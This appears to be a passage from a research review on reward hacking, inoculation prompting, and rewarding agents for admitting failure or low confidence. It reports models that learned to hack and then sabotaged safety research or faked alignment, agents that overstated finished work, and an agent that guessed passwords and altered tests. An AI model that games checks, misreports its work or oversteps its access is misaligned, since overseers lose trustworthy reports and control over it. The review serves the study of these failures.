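A developer who can't prevent every hack may still be able to limit what else the model learns from hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to hack the company's coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated situations, cooperating with malicious users, sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developer's aims. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three measures prevented this: stopping the hacking, training the model on a wide range of safety examples, and inoculation prompting.

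Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed, or even asking for it, and then removing the instruction after training. *Inoculation Prompting* gives an example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt says "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but goes back to answering in English once the prompt is removed.

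One explanation is that a model hacking with permission isn't disobeying anyone, so training doesn't strengthen disobedience. In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a member of a second project on the technique said they started with that theory but came to doubt it. In the newer account, the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training doesn't strengthen a hacking persona.

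Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result independently. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, and put hints about how to cheat in the prompt. They then scored the trained models on ten measures of misconduct, including whether a model would frame a colleague for a legal violation. Models that learned to hack scored substantially worse than models that didn't. When they added to the prompt that hacking counted as aligned behaviour, models still learned to hack, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack. The result comes from five training runs per condition, all on one model and one set of problems.

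A replication by the UK AI Security Institute gave less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained several open models that consistently learned to hack, but wider misconduct appeared only in some models and runs. The prompt that asked for hacking even produced the highest average rate of misconduct. When a reader asked about this, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to say much about inoculation.

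### Does the hacking stop when the permission ends?

Preventing wider misconduct is different from preventing hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked almost every time during training with an inoculation prompt and almost never once the prompt was removed. The December 2025 comparison tried the technique on Qwen3-4B, with much less consistent results. Some runs ended with little hacking, and others with almost as much as without inoculation. The prompt that protected best also harmed coding performance the most.

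*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the loss of performance. It found that even an arbitrary prompt, kept the same throughout training, can stop learned behaviour, wanted or unwanted, from appearing when the prompt is absent. Part of the apparent benefit of inoculation may therefore come from the model tying everything it learned to the training prompt. A fair test would compare an inoculation prompt with an irrelevant one of the same length.

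The prompt's wording can also matter. Mallen notes that in the work on supervised training, the best prompts described the particular hack, so the developer had to know about it in advance. But Anthropic found that general prompts worked well in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts with the prompt in place.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission to hack through earlier training instead of a prompt. They first trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, then on the same programming problems without the inoculation prompt. The model expressed this view when questioned and defended it in debate. But after it learned to hack, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not been trained on the documents. So a model can describe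 hacking as acceptable and still learn wider misconduct from it. This mismatch between stated views and behavior is less of a problem for Højmark and colleagues' experiments with invented documents, because they measured what the model did on its tasks.

Greenblatt is sceptical about how much inoculation achieves in practice. He writes that it doesn't overcome the overselling and unfinished work he saw in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He bases this on his experience with the finished models and doesn't compare versions trained with and without inoculation. Jose and Stastny note that the constitution Anthropic uses in training Claude includes inoculation, but we can't tell from this how much either model received or on which tasks.

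Greenblatt's observations don't contradict the experiments, which mainly tested for sabotage, deception and similar misconduct, not for unfinished work. He thinks inoculation might reduce the risk of a model scheming against its developers. Training could still produce an agent that skips 69 files and reports 80, even with inoculation working as intended, if the grader rewarded shallow work that nobody had identified as a hack.

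He expects inoculation prompting to be less effective if companies start training on real users' tasks. The agent attempts those tasks without an inoculation prompt, and the developer can't always rerun them with one, because the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file. The developer would then have to add the prompt to the record afterwards and train the model on actions it took without that instruction.

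## Can an agent be rewarded for admitting that it has not finished?

A penalty can deter false claims of completion only if the grader sometimes catches them. A developer can also give some credit for truthfully reporting failure, so that the agent has less to gain by lying. But if an admission gets too much credit, the agent will get the most reward by admitting failure without trying.

### How much credit an admission should earn

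A small model, which is an illustration and not a result from the literature, shows the limits on this credit. Success earns a reward of 1 and an honest report of failure earns $h$. The grader catches a false claim of success with probability $d$ and fines the agent $F$. If the grader misses it, the claim earns 1, the same as a real success. An agent that has failed therefore averages $(1-d) - dF$ by lying, and honesty scores at least as well if

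$$h \ge (1-d) - dF$$

The agent could also give up at the start and say so, which earns $h$. Trying has a cost $c$, perhaps from a length penalty, and succeeds with probability $p$. An agent that tries and admits any failure averages $p + (1-p)h - c$, which is more than $h$ if

$$h < 1 - \frac{c}{p}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $c = 0.1$, the credit has to stay below 0.83. How high it must be depends on the grader.

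| Chance of catching a false claim | Fine | Lowest credit that keeps the agent honest | Credits that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | None |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.83 |

If the grader catches 10% of false claims and there is no penalty for them, an agent that skips the work and claims success averages 0.9. Trying first and lying only after a failure averages 0.86, so the agent does best not to try. Raising the credit for admitting unfinished work above 0.9 would make the agent honest, but it still wouldn't try.

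Some value of $h$ satisfies both conditions only if

$$d\,(1 + F) > \frac{c}{p}$$

In the example, a grader that imposes no fines has to catch more than one false claim in six. On a harder task, where $p$ is 0.2, it has to catch more than half. Agents leave the most unfinished on hard tasks, so a weak grader fails where the developer most needs honest reports. The right credit also varies with difficulty. With $d = 0.5$ and no fine, a credit of 0.6 works well on the original task, but on the harder one the agent would give up at once.

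A fine can make up for a low detection rate, as the last row of the table shows, but the range of credits that work is too narrow to rely on. If the grader also wrongly flags 5% of real successes, a success earns 0.9 on average and the upper limit on the credit drops to 0.73, so no amount of credit works. Random checks of the work raise $d$ directly. Removing the length penalty also helps, because with $c = 0$ the agent is better off trying at any credit below 1.

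### Saying "I don't know"

In the model, the agent is assumed to know whether it has failed. An agent that opened 11 files has the information to say so, but an agent answering a factual question may be unsure whether its answer is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) covers this second case. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know".

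They propose choosing a confidence level $t$ and scoring a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then beats abstaining if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a confidence level of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.) Adding a constant to these scores and rescaling them turns them into 1 for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The confidence level is therefore the same thing as the credit for an admission.

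The rule needs a grader that recognises wrong answers. Suppose $t$ is 0.75 but the grader accepts half of all wrong answers as right. A wrong answer then averages −1 instead of −3, so the model scores best by answering whenever its confidence is above 0.5 instead of 0.75. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders may sometimes accept a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the confidence level, so that a model doesn't have to guess how cautious to be. But a model may not follow the rule it is given. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested prompts that told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the level reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings, and with 13 of them Gemma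 abstained more than 80% of the time when the level was 100%.

### What happens when developers train on these scores

Several groups have used abstention scores as training rewards. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a right-or-wrong reward with one that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The right-or-wrong reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-level reward preserved some of it. When a group of attempts contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the three-level reward gives the abstentions a higher advantage, whereas the right-or-wrong reward scores them all the same.

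*KARL* (2026) describes a drawback of the same three-level reward. Abstention rose rapidly early in training while accuracy fell. Some loss of accuracy is intended. With a penalty of 1, the confidence threshold is 0.5, so a model should decline a question it would get right 40% of the time, and it loses those right answers. But training may go further and make the model decline questions it would probably get right.

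*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. If a model answers with probability $\sigma$, the training signal for its decision to answer is multiplied by $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. It also multiplies the KL penalty's pull back towards the reference model. So once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty can quickly get it answering again.

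The collapse can happen only if answering every question would lose points on average and one shared part of the model controls whether it answers many different questions. Losses on hard questions then make the model answer easy ones less often too. A developer could easily miss this, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model makes fewer mistakes. In experiments by Che and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped, within ten training steps, answering questions it could still solve. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, answering eventually recovered. The proofs cover simplified models, not ordinary language models, so these small experiments are the main evidence that the mechanism matters in practice.

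A penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers is meant to stop the model answering when its confidence is below 0.82. But group-relative training cancels the scale of the penalty, so when a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, that answer gains as much from being right as it loses from being wrong. In such groups, training favours answering at any confidence above 0.5.

More generous credit for abstaining has worked better than the trade-off would suggest. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that only maximised this reward could decline every question. The trained model still answered many questions, and its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. Among the questions it attempted, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, a set of factual questions,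 and from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA, a set of science questions. The researchers attribute this to a moderate KL penalty, under which the model can gain reward with the smallest penalty by keeping the answers it is sure of and changing only the doubtful ones. The result therefore depends on how the reference model behaves and might not hold under a much weaker penalty.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of the reward for abstaining, which shifted models' trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

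A developer can also vary the credit by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a basic credit of $1 - p$ for abstaining, where $p$ is the agent's estimated chance of answering correctly. Answering is worth $p$ on average, so the agent should answer if $p$ is above 0.5. A fixed credit of 0.5 would give the same cut-off, but the varying credit doubles the difference in average reward between answering and abstaining. At $p = 0.8$, answering is ahead by 0.6 instead of 0.3. The credit for abstaining is close to 1 on questions the agent can hardly ever answer, so the method would be a poor way to teach it to attempt harder questions. During training, the method also lowers the credit if the agent abstains too often and raises it if the agent abstains too rarely.

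The most careful comparison gives little support to reinforcement learning. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' rule. They ran four variants of the training three times each and found no consistent gain from the changes they tested. They also trained a separate selector to judge whether each of the original model's answers was right, and showed only the answers that passed. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the original model's own confidence. Of the released answers, 14.5% were wrong with the selector and 23.0% with the filter.

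On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector beat the filter but still scored worse than a system that always abstained. A system can therefore learn when to abstain on one set of questions and still misjudge when to abstain on another. The reinforcement learning runs used only 504 questions, and the selector learned from 2,000, so the study doesn't show that selectors are better in general.

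### Rewarding an accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can always answer and state how confident it is. The user or developer then decides how much confidence to require. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models this way with the reward

$$y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If an answer is right 60% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and stating complete confidence earns 0.20. In general, the best a model can do is state its true chance $p$, which earns $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

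Not every measure of accurate confidence preserves the incentive to be correct. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns an average reward of about −0.07. The model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and state zero confidence in it, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the incentive survives if the confidence term is suitably bounded.

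They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table also gives averages for six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
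|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On unfamiliar questions it halved the error, but the remaining 21-point gap is large for a user deciding whether to check an answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of reward by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

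Che and colleagues recommend this design as the remedy for collapse. The model reports a confidence on every question, and the developer applies the cut-off for abstaining only after training, so training cannot push the model to always or never abstain. In their experiments, this raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered.

Even so, a confidence reward can weaken the incentive to work on hard tasks. With a reward for correctness alone, raising the chance of success by 10 percentage points always adds 0.1 to the expected reward. With a reward of $p^2$, going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17, but going from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. If the extra work adds 0.05 in length penalties, an agent should do it on the easy task and skip it on the hard one, while still reporting its low confidence accurately. The experiments had no such length penalty, so they don't test this.

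### A separate report, rewarded only for honesty

A developer can avoid the trade-off between honesty and effort by grading the report separately from the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a "confession" after its main answer. When prompted by a system message, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting a failure doesn't lower that reward. Admitting failure also earns no more than truthfully reporting success, so the model has no incentive to stop trying.

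In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence although the counts were wrong, which could have fooled a careless grader. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the sentence-length requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct such as hacking, scheming and breaking instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share of misconduct that the model confessed to. That share would be about 91% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, but only 56% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

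According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That explanation is plausible, but it means the method is limited by what the agent knows, since an agent that wrongly believes its code works can't confess that it doesn't. Confessions should work better in the case of the 80 files, because the agent's own record shows that it opened only 11. Greenblatt's experience is consistent with this, since Opus 4.5 readily admitted unfinished work when he asked about it directly.

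The grader that scores a confession is itself a proxy. It usually can't establish what the model did, so it may reward a report that only looks honest. OpenAI argues that it is generally easier for a model to give a truthful account backed by evidence than to invent a consistent story that satisfies the grader. The grader doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. If it accepts 60% of true admissions and 50% of false denials, admitting still scores better on average. But if the model learns to write denials that the grader accepts 70% of the time, training will favour the denials.

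OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both the main answer and the confession. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, so the weak judge's scores rose while a stronger judge's scores fell. Meanwhile, its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures to comply. This is good evidence that a weak judge doesn't automatically produce dishonest confessions, though it comes from a small proof of concept. Agents can also sometimes manufacture evidence, as Codex did with the faked video of a bug. And a model whose honesty depends on what it believes about its grader might confess less when it thinks nobody will compare its report with the log.

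Developers could also undermine the separation by discarding training attempts in which the model confesses to a hack, because training would then reinforce only the hacks it didn't confess. Confessions also don't change the main answer, so a user who receives a false claim about 80 files benefits only if someone requests the confession and reads it.

### When the task can't be finished

If a task is impossible, an agent should say so as soon as it has good evidence. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ImpasseBench, which takes 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks and adds faults to the agent's working environment, such as a source folder the agent can't edit or a missing package it can't install. Six of the twelve faults can be removed only with outside help. Others clear when the agent tries again, so an agent that gives up at the first error also does badly.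 Each agent has 80 steps, and a set of rules marks the step at which it has seen enough to know that it needs help.

Across eight models, agents facing one of the six lasting faults saw enough evidence of the fault in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash found that the administrator account owned the source folder. It kept trying to get in, including by guessing passwords, and later altered the test set-up so the tests would run substitute code. It continued until it ran out of steps.

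The agents could already end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified. Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. Among pairs of runs in which the agent saw enough evidence both with and without the tool, 34.0% of the runs without it exhausted the budget, compared with 6.7% of the runs with it. The effect varied greatly between models. "Unsafe requests" in the table include guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and tampering with existing tests.

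| Model | Hit the limit, no tool | Hit the limit, with tool | Unsafe requests, no tool | Unsafe requests, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 18.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 4.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 4.1% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training that rewards completion. That fits the trade-off, since an agent that gets no reward for admitting it hasn't finished and no penalty for extra steps has no reason to stop. But they gave agents the tool and its instructions without training any models, so no reward changed. The improvement shows that these models could already stop much sooner when the option was explicit. Because the tool and instructions were introduced together, we can't tell which made the difference.

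Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. For this model, again without training, the researchers added a monitor that pointed out the accumulated evidence and supplied a partly completed request for help. In a separate set of tasks with lasting faults, the agent asked for help in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3%. After each request, a script removed the fault and let the agent continue, and the share of tasks it eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

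ImpasseBench gives no usable rate of false completion claims. Agents marked their work as verified in 5,674 runs that were eligible for an audit. The audit found support for 37 of these claims, contradicted 17, and left the rest unresolved. A judge model found that nearly all of the agents' requests for help fully described the fault, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had done and checked, which a person taking over the 80-file review would need.

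The tool also caused some agents to give up too soon. When the working environment failed for two calls and then recovered, the agent asked for help and made no repair in ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. Chen and colleagues suggest using their labels in future training. A reward for asking for help would then correspond to $h$, and a developer could withhold it until the agent had seen enough evidence and tried the reasonable remedies, so stopping at the first error wouldn't earn it. The agent might still learn to run the expected checks as a formality and then ask for help with work it could have done. The developer would therefore also need to test the agent on tasks where the obstacle looks permanent but isn't.
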